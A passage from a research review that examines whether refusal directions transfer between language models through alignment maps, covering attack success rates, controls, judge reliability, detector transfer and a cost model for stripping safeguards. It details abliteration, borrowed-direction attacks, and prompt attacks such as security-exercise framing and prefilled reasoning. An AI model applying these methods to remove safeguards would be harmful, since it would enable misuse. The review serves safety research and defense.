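If the donor and target differ by a known change of coordinates, called an alignment map, the attacker can apply the same change to the direction. In the two-dimensional example, turning (0.6, 0.8) by 90 degrees gives the target's own refusal direction, (−0.8, 0.6), and removing that from (−7, 4) leaves no refusal component. Nobody knows the map in advance, but an attacker can estimate it by running the same text through both models, pairing up the activations, and fitting a function that predicts the target's activations from the donor's. The text does not have to involve refusals.

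Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, explain why this might work. They suppose that models trained on similar text learn the same set of features, and that each model's activations are a compressed view of one larger shared space. Let $u(x)$ be the position of an input in that space. Then

$$h_S(x) = P_S\,u(x) + b_S, \qquad h_T(x) = P_T\,u(x) + b_T,$$

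where $h_S$ and $h_T$ are the donor's and target's activations, $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the two compressions, and $b_S$ and $b_T$ are constant offsets. Undoing the donor's compression as far as possible and applying the target's gives a linear map $A = P_T P_S^{+}$, where $P_S^{+}$ is the approximate inverse of $P_S$. A refusal direction is a difference between two average activations, so the offsets cancel and the translated direction is simply $A r$. A small donor may have discarded features that a larger target uses, and no map can restore those.

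Bello and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. They fitted maps on general text, adding some chat transcripts for the chat versions. A translated direction for mentioning dogs made the larger model continue an unrelated sentence by mentioning a dog-catcher. On a range of multiple-choice questions about behavior, translated directions shifted the larger model's answers much as its own directions did. A refusal direction also carried over between the two models. These conditions are favorable because both models come from one developer and share a tokenizer. Their hypothesis covers only models that share a tokenizer and training data, and they leave open whether directions transfer between model families.

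A map is also only as good as the text behind it. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted maps by ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients. Along an axis where the donor's activations vary by a total of $s^2$ over the fitting text, the map keeps a fraction

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda}$$

of a direction. Where the text varies a lot, this is close to 1. Where it hardly varies, the fraction is close to 0, and the map erases that part of the direction. From this the researchers derived a coverage score, the share of a direction's length that survives, which needs no labeled data from the target. It tracked the success of transfer in more than 16,000 runs.

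In one example, a direction distinguishes right from wrong answers to science questions. A map fitted on ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the improvement that the target model's own direction gave, even though 600 of those questions came from the same science test. The map was fitted on questions alone, but the direction applies to a question followed by a possible answer. Adding unlabeled examples of questions with possible answers raised the figure to 88%. Similarly, a map fitted on harmless text carried over only about half the effect of adding a refusal direction. Such a map can translate a direction, but it may lose the part that appears only when a model processes harmful requests.

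### Finding a shared direction or building a new one

Adding harmful requests to the fitting text fills the gap, but it can also make a transfer look perfect when the donor contributed nothing. A linear map between two 4,096-dimensional models has almost 17 million adjustable numbers. If there are fewer prompts than dimensions, and the donor's activations for them are linearly independent, some linear map sends each activation exactly to the target's activation for the same prompt. That map also sends the donor's averages for harmful and harmless prompts to the target's averages, and therefore sends the donor's refusal direction to the target's native one. The same match would occur if random vectors replaced the donor's activations.

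In practice, fits use penalties or more data to limit this problem, but the concern remains. Copying a direction may also save an attacker little effort, because anyone who has run harmful and harmless prompts through the target model can subtract the average activations to get its native direction without a donor model. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point about their own refusal results, which they treat as evidence that the two models' mechanisms correspond, not as a way to save effort.

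A good match between two models is even weaker evidence when the map between them is more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm perfectly to any neural network. In its experiments the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random, untrained weights. Researchers who join the front of one network to the back of another through a learned layer face a similar problem. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that such hybrids of small image classifiers could be accurate even when the joined layers came from quite different depths. They suspect that the connecting layer had found an input that happened to work but differed from what the receiving network normally gets.

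A rotation is a stricter test because it cannot stretch or skew anything. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, set out what each kind of change preserves:

| Change of coordinates | Lengths | Angles | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with uniform scaling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any invertible linear map | No | No | Yes |

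A general linear map between two models changes a direction differently depending on whether the direction is added to an activation or used to measure it. If the target model doubles the donor's first coordinate, the donor's direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.2, 0.8) for adding or subtracting, but (0.3, 0.8) for measuring. Refusal removal uses one vector for both steps, so when the map stretches the space, a translated vector can be right for one step and wrong for the other. If the map is a rotation, the two versions are identical.

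Bosco and Srinivasan chose a rotation for their transfer experiments because a more flexible map could build the target's refusal direction itself. They write that a rotation has no freedom to do so, which is slightly too strong, because some rotation will carry any one direction onto any other, and fitting on harmful and harmless prompts could find it. But a rotation can match many directions at once only if the angles between them agree in both models. Better evidence that the map didn't build the direction comes from testing on prompts left out of the fit and from deliberately fitting on mismatched prompts. When Bosco and Srinivasan did the latter, a harm detector carried across by the rotation performed worse than chance.

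The activations of real language models do seem to differ by roughly a rotation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models trained separately on different languages by testing whether a sentence's activation in one model could retrieve its translation in another. Without a map between the models, this worked 0.2% of the time, which is consistent with the argument that directions cannot simply be copied. A single rotation raised the rate to 88.7%. More flexible maps predicted the activations with less error but retrieved fewer correct translations, apparently because they distorted the angles between activations.

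Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested how directions translated from one model affect another model's output. For each word, they computed the direction in a model's activations that most encourages the model to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to translate the directions for 300 others. Across 56 pairings of models from different families, the translated directions' side effects on other words closely resembled those of the target model's own directions, with a rank correlation of 0.78 halfway through the network. The best map more flexible than a rotation reached 0.85, mostly by rescaling individual axes, and maps fitted on shuffled words scored zero.

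Part of the reason may be that most of these models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it. Rotating the activations does not change their lengths, so the next layer's weights can compensate for the rotation, but they cannot compensate for an uneven stretch. The angles within each model are therefore a real property of that model. Murphy and Brostow point out that this does not explain why two models would have the same angles.

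### Whether models converge

One proposed explanation is the 2024 Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which models' representations grow more alike as the models improve, whatever their design or training data, because they are all learning about the same world. If this is right, alignment maps should work better with each generation. Gupta and colleagues warn that a single activation attack might eventually work on many models.

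Researchers often compare two models' activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities among inputs in one model match those in the other. Rotating either model's activations leaves the score unchanged. Gupta and colleagues found CKA scores from about 0.4 to 0.99 between independent models whose activations had almost no cosine similarity. This looks like strong evidence that the models share a structure but represent it in different coordinates.

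CKA scores can be misleadingly high, though. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated sets of activations score higher as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of inputs. Gupta and colleagues had between 20 and 50 dimensions for every passage, so chance may account for much of their result. Deeper models also score higher when researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs to measure the score produced by chance alone.

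They applied the correction to 204 pairings of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected similarity did not rise systematically with model size. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of whether two models agree on each input's nearest neighbors. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the link between similarity and performance is limited to a nearest-neighbor measure, although it describes the evidence that representations align as overwhelming.

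This matters for alignment maps because a rotation works only if all the angles match, and shared neighbors do not guarantee that. Language models may be more similar to each other than to vision models. Murphy and Brostow used a version of CKA that corrects for the number of dimensions and found an average similarity of 0.78 between word directions in language models from different families, against 0.002 for shuffled words. Some of that similarity comes from the output vocabulary rather than what the layers have learned, since the score was still 0.57 after they replaced the layers with random ones. Similarity also stopped rising at around a billion parameters, so there was no sign that larger models become steadily easier to align.

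Even if models converged fully in their knowledge of the world, they might still represent refusal differently, because each developer trains refusal with its own examples and its own rules about what to decline. Murphy and Brostow ran their main tests on models without refusal training, and on directions for single words.

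## What experiments on transfer between models found

Three studies from the autumn of 2026 applied interventions from one model to another and measured how many more harmful requests the second model complied with. Bosco and Srinivasan paired models with very different internal designs. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) tested all 42 ordered pairs of seven small models. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) moved directions from small models to larger ones in the same family and measured harmful actions instead of harmful answers.

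Transferred directions raised compliance in all three studies. Their effect relative to that of a native direction varied widely, partly because the researchers set up their comparisons differently.

| Study | Models | Data from the target | Controls | Result against the native direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with four kinds of design | Activations on harmful and harmless prompts | Random directions; mismatched prompts, for a harm detector only | Better in three transfers, worse in three |
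| Sudakov and colleagues | Seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 8 billion | Activations on general prompts; 39 harmful requests for tuning | No intervention; rival alignment maps | Native rate plotted as a ceiling, without figures |
| Bonás and colleagues | Three pairs of siblings, with targets of 14, 27 and 70 billion | Activations on harmless tool tasks; harmful requests for tuning | Random directions; shuffled labels; a direction for calling any tool | Better in one pair, worse in two |

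All the researchers had to run the target model and record its activations, so none of these results shows that a direction works on a new model without that step. They also all used harmful requests on the target, either to fit the alignment map or to tune the strength of the intervention.

### Transferred and native directions compared

Bosco and Srinivasan paired transformers, the design behind most language models, with state-space models, which update a running summary of the text instead of using attention. They removed a direction from each target and measured the attack success rate:

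| Donor and target | Unaltered | Native | Transferred | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Mistral 7B to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral 7B | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
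| Falcon3-Mamba to Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

The unaltered Mistral model already complied with 26.5% of the harmful requests. Removing a random direction left the rate at 27.0%, while removing the direction found in Falcon-Mamba raised it to 60.0%, ten points higher than removing Mistral's own direction did. Transferred directions worked better than the model's own in all three transfers into a transformer and worse in all three transfers into a state-space model.

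A borrowed direction can work better than a native one because a native direction is only a difference of averages, and Wollschläger and colleagues had already found directions that work better. The native directions here were also easy to beat. They made the target models comply with at most about half of the requests, whereas Arditi and colleagues reached 75% to 80% on Llama and Qwen models of similar size, though they used different requests and scored replies differently.

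For this table, Bosco and Srinivasan fitted flexible alignment maps on harmful and harmless prompts, so the target's refusal direction may have come from the maps rather than from the donor model. That would explain why two different donors produced exactly 36.5% on Falcon-Mamba, although the match may be a coincidence.

The researchers therefore repeated the test with a rotation. Removing the rotated direction from Falcon-Mamba gave 44.0% with Llama as the donor and 45.0% with Mistral, compared with 41.5% for Falcon-Mamba's own direction and under 10% for random ones. This is the study's best evidence that the donor's direction itself carries over.

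Sudakov and colleagues fitted their maps on about a thousand general instructions and used harmful requests only to choose how strongly to apply each transferred direction. Their results on JailbreakBench average a 48.7% attack success rate over the 42 pairs. When they instead kept the strength that suited the donor, the average was about 40%. They present the native rate as an upper bound but only plot it, so their reported numbers do not give the share of the native effect that survives transfer.

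*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) reports the largest reductions, with refusal rates falling from 92–99% to 0–14% in transfers between eight pairs of models. These results deserve little weight, because the single-author preprint reports using 300 harmful prompts from a benchmark that contains only 100 and describes one of its target models inconsistently.

### Unsafe tool calls in larger siblings

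Bonás and colleagues studied models that can call tools, which means they can issue commands to other software. In one test, a user asked a recruitment assistant to exclude applicants who went to public schools or lived in poor neighborhoods. The unaltered Ministral 3 14B refused and explained that this would be discriminatory. When the researchers added a direction from the eight-billion-parameter model in the same family, it proposed a command that would apply the filter. The researchers counted such proposals but did not execute them. They counted a harmful command even if the text of the same reply refused the request.

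Their direction is a relative of the refusal direction, not the same thing. It separates harmful requests that led the donor to make unsafe calls from harmful requests that did not, and the researchers added it to the activations instead of removing it. They fitted the alignment maps on harmless tool tasks only. Each target answered 40 test scenarios in five languages, four times each, under an instruction to refuse unethical requests. The table gives the rise in unsafe calls in percentage points:

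| Target | Transferred | Native, same strength | Native, separately tuned strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.01 | Not tested | 0.88, at half the strength |
| Ministral 3 14B | 3.62 | 7.38 | 7.38, at the same strength |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.50 | 45.75 | 76.82, at twice the strength |

The researchers tuned each direction's strength on separate scenarios, limiting how much the model's ordinary tool use could suffer. This is a reasonable test of each method's best result, but it doesn't separate the quality of a direction from its strength. On Llama, the native direction led by 49 points after separate tuning and by 18 points at equal strength. On Qwen, the transferred direction led by 75 points, but it had twice the strength of the native one. Without an equal-strength result, we can't tell how much of that lead came from the extra strength.

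A shortage of examples may also have weakened the native direction on Qwen. Estimating it requires examples of the target model misbehaving, but Qwen3.5 27B made only 8 unsafe calls in 800 test responses, even without the instruction to refuse. A smaller model from the same family that misbehaves more often could therefore yield a better direction. This would not help with an ordinary refusal direction, because estimating one requires harmful requests but no harmful behavior.

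### Why some pairs transferred better than others

The average of 48.7% in Sudakov and colleagues' study hides a range from 6.8% to 84.7%. Averaging their JailbreakBench results separately for each target and each donor gives the following attack success rates:

| Model | As target | As donor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64% | 21% |
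| Qwen2.5 3B | 49% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16% | 61% |

A direction from a different model family could work about as well as one from the same family. A direction from Qwen2.5 7B worked on Llama 3.2 1B 84.0% of the time, about as often as one from Llama 3.1 8B. In reverse, a direction from Llama 3.2 1B worked on Qwen2.5 7B only 37.4% of the time.

Gemma was by far the most resistant to directions from other models. Sudakov and colleagues found that maps involving Gemma reproduced activations less accurately than other maps did, and that Gemma's layers corresponded less clearly to those of other models. These problems cannot be the whole explanation, because directions from Gemma worked well on other models, and transfer between two models uses the same two maps in either direction. Gemma's refusals may be harder to suppress with this kind of intervention. A figure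 for how well Gemma's own direction suppresses them would settle the question.

In both the Llama and Qwen families, the success rate fell as the target model grew. If that trend continued, borrowed directions would have little effect on the largest open-weight models. But the trend rests on only three sizes per family, and native directions may also weaken with size.

The two smaller Qwen models were poor donors, and some of their successes look doubtful. In six pairs with one of them as the donor, the setting that scored best during tuning strengthened the donor's refusal direction instead of suppressing it. These pairs still reached attack success rates of 11% to 36%, more likely because the intervention disrupted the target model in general than because it removed the model's refusals.

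Sudakov and colleagues' results also give reason for caution about judging an alignment map by its accuracy. Their map reproduced activations much better than a plain neural network fitted to the same data, but it did not make refusals easier to remove. The plain network also averages about 49% on JailbreakBench across its 42 pairs, although they leave it out of their averaged comparison of refusal results.

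Bosco and Srinivasan found that transfer was similarly uneven between model designs. They rotated Llama's refusal direction into RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and removing that direction raised attack success from 3.0% to 54.7%. But removing a random direction raised it to 32.3%, so more than half of the increase did not depend on the right direction. They tested only one version of RWKV-6.

Zamba2 combines state-space components with attention. Removing the transferred direction from the output of the state-space part raised attack success from 8.9% to 93.3%, compared with 22.8% for a random direction. Removing it from the output of the attention part gave only 16.7%, compared with 8.9%, a difference the researchers do not consider decisive. Refusal in this model seems to depend mainly on the state-space part, so testing only the attention part would have missed most of the effect.

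### What the controls rule out

Random directions of the same size had very little effect in most of the experiments. They were used to test whether removing or adding almost anything might confuse a model enough to make it comply. In the larger models that Bonás and colleagues tested, three random directions changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.63 points. But the 3.62-point rise on Ministral is hard to tell from chance, because the confidence intervals for the difference between it and the random directions' effects extend down to zero.

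Sudakov and colleagues don't report tests of random directions for refusal, but their less successful maps provide a similar comparison. When they carried a direction from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.2 1B, their own map reached 83.6% and a simpler map reached 1.7%. Both maps started from the same direction, and the researchers tuned the strength for each, so applying a direction strongly was not enough on its own.

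As a control, Bosco and Srinivasan passed random directions through the same map as the refusal direction, then subtracted any overlap with the target model's own refusal direction. This kept refusal out of the control, but it also meant the control couldn't show whether the map itself produces the target's refusal direction, even from unrelated directions. Fitting the map on mismatched prompts is a more informative test of this.

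Bosco and Srinivasan ran the mismatched test on a harm detector, a direction that scores prompts by how harmful they appear. Its accuracy is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Accuracy was 1.00 after a rotation fitted on matched prompts and 0.33 after one fitted on mismatched prompts. They did not report the same test for attack success, so the evidence that transfer depends on a real correspondence between models is stronger for recognizing harm than for refusing it. Zhao and colleagues showed that models represent these two separately.

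The controls in the tool-calling study also cast doubt on whether the transferred direction works because it contains information about unsafe behavior. Bonás and colleagues estimated another direction after shuffling the labels that marked which harmful requests had led to unsafe calls, so it should contain no such information. It had almost no effect on Qwen and Ministral, but on Llama 3.1 70B it raised unsafe calls by 46.50 points, compared with 27.50 points for the transferred direction at the same strength.

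The researchers tried only one shuffle, which could have resembled the true labels by chance. The result may also mean that many directions estimated from harmful requests make this model more likely to act on them. A second control is consistent with that explanation. It used a direction for calling any tool, estimated on the target model from the same harmful requests. This direction raised unsafe calls by 41.38 points on Llama and 8.00 on Ministral, more than the transferred direction did on either model. On Qwen, it raised them by 19.00 points, compared with 76.01 for the transferred direction.

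In the donor models, the direction for unsafe calls and the direction for any call were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Bonás and colleagues may therefore have transferred mostly a tendency to call tools when the request is harmful, whether or not the call itself is unsafe. The models' accuracy on legitimate tool tasks hardly changed, so this was not a general tendency to call tools. The distinction may not matter much to someone worried about misuse, but it weakens the claim that a specific safety mechanism carried over from small models to large ones.

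### How far the judges can be trusted

Language models judged the replies in all three studies. Bonás and colleagues used a DeepSeek model as their main judge, and for Llama 3.1 70B they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 judge every candidate response. No people labeled any of the responses. Claude and Grok disagreed on 58.93% of the 952 candidates. Unsafe calls rose by 30.00 points with Claude as the judge, 27.50 with DeepSeek and 11.38 with Grok. Because they rose under all three judges, the increase itself is fairly secure, but its size depends on the judge.

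Bosco and Srinivasan checked their automated judge against two human raters, who agreed with it 94.8% of the time. The judge's mistakes always overstated the success of an attack. They note that this makes their defensive results conservative. But their removal results may be overstated, because some of the compliance the judge counted may not have been real.

Sudakov and colleagues used the same judge, Llama Guard 3, which can count repetitive text as compliance. When they tuned the native directions, they excluded settings that produced mostly empty or repetitive text. They describe no such check for the transferred directions, which they tuned for the highest attack success, so some of their 48.7% may be broken replies.

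### Detectors carried over more reliably

A harm detector only has to read the target model's activations, while a refusal direction has to change what the model does. Bosco and Srinivasan rotated harm detectors from Llama and Mistral into Falcon-Mamba and tested them on eight categories of prompts, leaving each category out of the fitting in turn. The transferred detectors averaged 0.95, the same as Falcon-Mamba's own. In the hardest category, the transferred detector scored 0.75 and the native one 0.78. Since both did worse in the same category, they are probably detecting the same signal.

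A transferred detector could help a developer who needs to protect a new model but has few labeled examples. The researchers gave a transferred detector and a newly trained one the same number of labeled prompts from Falcon-Mamba, between 4 and 64, and tested both on a kind of harm that neither had seen. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the transferred detector caught 74.2% of the harmful ones and the new detector caught 62.8%.

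The transferred detector also benefited from plentiful labels on Llama, which a developer with an older, well-studied model would have too. The gain disappeared when the test prompts resembled the labeled ones, so the useful information from Llama was about unfamiliar kinds of harm.

Bosco and Srinivasan's defense adds a refusal direction when a detector fires. It did no better than returning a fixed refusal message whenever the same detector fired, and both methods wrongly refused almost half of a difficult set of harmless prompts. The detector is the useful part for a defender, but it still needs checking against real users' prompts.

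Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a paper from November, compared the two uses of a direction more systematically. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Within each model, they looked for the best direction for detecting a concept and the best one for changing the model's behavior, among the directions

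$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, such as true and false answers. The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much activations vary within a class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $\lambda$ controls how much that variation affects the direction.

Suppose the difference of averages is (3, 4), activations within a class have a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 4 in the second, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the formula divides each coordinate by its variance and gives (3, 1). When $\lambda$ is very large, the result points along (3, 4). The direction (3, 1) makes a better detector because it relies less on the dimension in which examples of the same class differ most, but that is not a reason to prefer it for changing behavior.

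In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for changing behavior was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detecting the concept was. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction is a difference of averages, so this result suggests it is better suited to changing behavior than to detection.

They then transferred both kinds of direction between the models with maps fitted on neutral text. For detectors, they calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that survived:

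$$\text{share retained} = \frac{A_{\text{transferred}} - 0.5}{A_{\text{native}} - 0.5},$$

where $A$ is the same accuracy measure as above. If a native detector scored 0.90 and a transferred one 0.84, the share would be 0.34/0.40, or 85%. The actual shares were 81% to 91%. For interventions, they divided the effect of the transferred direction by that of the native one, and this share was lower than the detector's in 11 of 12 cases, one for each ordered pair of models and each concept.

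Sadeghi and Becker set the strength of every intervention so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. This avoids the main problem with the Qwen result in the tool-calling study, where a large gap in effect coincided with a large gap in strength. They found a consistent tendency, but nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance for strong and weak transfer. They also did not test refusal, and they only added directions and did not remove any. Still, their finding agrees with what Armstrong and colleagues found when they transferred a refusal direction between models using a map fitted on harmless text.

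Bonás and colleagues also used their transferred direction defensively, subtracting it to make models more cautious, this time without an instruction to refuse. On Llama 3.1 70B, unsafe calls fell by 35.15 points, compared with 29.92 for the native direction at the same strength. On Ministral 3 14B, they fell by 7.65 points, compared with 10.54 for the native direction. Qwen3.5 27B made too few unsafe calls for the researchers to tune a reduction.

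### Larger, newer and hardened targets

Bosco and Srinivasan, and Sudakov and colleagues, tested refusal directions on ordinary chat models with one to eight billion parameters. At that size, a direction from a different family, or even from a model without attention, can make a target answer many requests it would otherwise refuse. Results for a particular pair of models are hard to predict, as Gemma's results as a target and as a donor show. Above eight billion parameters, Bonás and colleagues provide evidence only for tool calls. In both models where they compared directions at equal strength, the native direction increased unsafe calls more than the transferred one did.

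The largest target in the three studies had 70 billion parameters, and the strongest open-weight models are several times larger. None of the studies tested a target trained specifically to withstand attacks on its internals. Such training could move or spread out the refusal signal, so that a direction from an ordinary donor no longer matches anything the target uses to refuse.

The studies also provide little evidence about the quality of the harmful answers. Bosco and Srinivasan checked that replies stayed coherent in their main rotation test, and Bonás and colleagues found that accuracy on legitimate tool tasks changed by less than three points, but neither check shows whether a harmful answer is correct.

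Nobody has yet directly tested how well refusal directions transfer from old models to new ones. The seven models that Sudakov and colleagues used all date from 2024, and each pair in the tool-calling study belongs to a single generation. Sadeghi and Becker paired Llama 3.1 with newer Qwen and Gemma models, but they studied truthfulness and sentiment. An experiment on refusal would need to take a direction from one model, apply it to successive later releases, and compare it each time with a direction found on the later model itself and applied at equal strength.

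## How far transfer lowers an attacker's cost

If a refusal direction found on an old model also worked on a new one, the attacker would not have to search for a direction on the new model. They would still need hardware to run the new model, software that supports its architecture, and tests to check that the altered model works. How much transfer helps therefore depends on how much time and money the search takes compared with everything else.

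### A simple cost model

Let $F$ be the cost of everything that transfer cannot remove, and $s$ the cost of searching for a working direction on the target. Without transfer, the first stripped copy, meaning the first copy without its refusals, costs $F + s$. An attacker who tries transfer first spends $m$ on fitting an alignment map and testing the translated direction. With probability $p$ the direction fails and the attacker has to search anyway. The average cost is then

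$$F + m + ps.$$

$F$ appears in both totals, so it has no bearing on whether transfer is worth trying. Transfer pays when $m < (1-p)s$, that is, when the map costs less than the search it saves on average. But a large $F$ makes any saving a small part of the bill. The costs in this table are invented, in arbitrary units, to illustrate two cases:

| | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
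| Costs that transfer cannot remove ($F$) | 95 | 95 |
| Search on the target ($s$) | 5 | 400 |
| Fitting and testing a map ($m$) | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that transfer fails ($p$) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total without transfer | 100 | 495 |
| Average total when trying transfer first | 102.5 | 300 |

On the ordinary model, the map costs 5 and has an even chance of avoiding a search that also costs 5, so using it raises the attacker's average total by 2.5. Even a free map that always worked would save only 5% of the total. On the hardened model, the same map has an even chance of avoiding a search that costs 400, so using it lowers the average total by 195, or 39%.

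A defense that works by making the search for a refusal direction take more work gives attackers the strongest reason to try a direction from another model. If the search takes 400 units of work and mapping a direction from another model takes 5, the mapping is worth trying even if it fails 98% of the time.

The hardened case may overstate how much transfer helps the attacker, though, because the training that makes the search harder may also make an ordinary donor's direction less likely to work. If $p$ rises to 0.9, the average total is 460, a reduction of only 7%.

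The attacker may also have an alternative that costs less than the search. Fine-tuning, usually the most damaging attack in *TamperBench*, needs no refusal direction. If fine-tuning the hardened model cost 50 units, an attacker would choose it over a 400-unit search. The total cost would then be 145 units without transfer and 125 on average with it, so transfer would save 20 units instead of 195. Transfer saves a lot only if every other way past the refusals also has a high cost.

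The formula treats transfer as either a success or a failure, but many of the directions in the transfer experiments removed only some refusals. A direction that partly works might give the search a better starting point, and a failed transfer would then leave less work than the formula assumes.

It also counts $m$ and $s$ separately, although they overlap. Every published map requires activations from the target, and if these come partly from harmful requests, they already yield a native direction. On an ordinary model, fitting a map may therefore take as much work as the search it is supposed to replace.

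### The search on ordinary models

Subtracting averages gives a different candidate direction at every layer, and some work much better than others, so most of the search consists of trying candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested their candidates on a small separate set of requests and kept the one that best controlled refusals while changing little else.

Removing refusals with a direction required no training run and no examples of harmful answers, unlike the fine-tuning attacks published in 2023. The cost of those attacks is now mostly of historical interest, because an attacker no longer has to pay for a training run to remove refusals from an ordinary model.

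According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), removing refusals currently takes a few hundred prompts and a single GPU. The law firm Akerman warned its clients that automated software does this in minutes on consumer hardware and requires no specialist knowledge. That can only apply to models small enough for such hardware.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured how much an attacker needs to search. It used two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one defended against malicious fine-tuning with SEAM and the other with TAR. The full search tried 96 variants of the edit on each model. Ten variants, chosen for their results on separate requests, achieved on average 85% of the full search's success rate.

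The average combines two quite different results. On the SEAM model, ten variants reached success rates of 70%, 96% and 93% on three test sets, nearly the same as all 96 variants. On the TAR model, ten variants reached 15%, 52% and 61%, compared with 26%, 68% and 77% for the full search. The TAR figures are less certain, because the paper elsewhere gives 33% instead of 77% for the same search on the last test set.

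Kuo and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of the variants produced a harmful answer, but someone who wants to share a single file has to choose one variant. The single variant that looked best for the SEAM model scored 58%, 84% and 8% on the three test sets. On the third, choosing five variants instead of one raised the rate to 90%. A short search can therefore produce a poor choice, so an attacker also has to check the result.

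That checking belongs to $F$, because an attacker must do it whether the direction is borrowed or native. It is also easy to get wrong. Removal software usually counts refusals by looking for typical phrases in the first part of a reply. Young found that these counts differed from a trained judge's verdicts by an average of 7 percentage points per model. The software also limits how far an edit may change the model's probabilities for the first token of a reply, but this limit did not reliably prevent the model from losing ability. An attacker who trusts both measures may end up with a model that still refuses or has become less capable.

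### The bill for a large model

GLM-5.3 is far too large for a home computer, so removing its refusals cost more. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), the Anthropic team that tested the model spent about 2,200 GPU hours, or roughly $4,400, abliterating it. The altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions.

The team estimated that people who had done this before would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200. Knowing from earlier models what tends to work would thus cut the computing bill by almost three quarters, without a donor direction or an alignment map.

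These figures also imply that even a perfect borrowed direction would save a practised team less than $1,200 in computing, because part of that sum pays for running and checking the model. The figures leave out salaries, which could easily exceed the computing bill. They also do not separate the search from the other work, so $s$ and $F$ cannot be calculated from them.

Attackers also had options that took less work than abliteration. Vonk lists the success rate of each method that Fasano and colleagues used to attack GLM-5.3. Telling the model that it was taking part in a security exercise worked 64% of the time. Writing the start of the model's reasoning as though it had already decided to help worked 92% of the time, and abliteration worked every time. In that test, abliteration added only eight percentage points to the success rate attackers could get without changing the weights.

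For some tasks there is little refusal to remove. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. It found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, when it worked as an agent (CAISI, 2026). An attacker who wanted only that help could set $s$ to zero.

### Whether newer models are harder to strip

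If the search took more work with each generation of models, transfer would become more valuable. The developer of one removal method has said that the usual technique, removing a refusal direction, works easily on older models but is badly inadequate on the latest ones. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. Two pairs came from Qwen and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters.

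Young gave every removal method the same prompts and the same nominal budget of 100 trials on each model, then tested the altered models on 972 other harmful requests and counted how many they still refused. After methods that remove refusal directions, the newer release in a pair had a refusal rate between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than the older one's.

Most of these differences could have come from random variation between runs. Only the increase in the OLMo pair was clearly larger than that variation by both of Young's estimates. The increase in the Gemma pair came entirely from requests for malicious code. On the public test sets, refusals were easier to remove from the newer Gemma than from the older one.

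The refusals that remain after a fixed budget don't measure an attacker's cost, because the attacker can buy more trials. The results do suggest that $s$ has risen for some models, but not as part of a general trend that would make transfer more useful each year.

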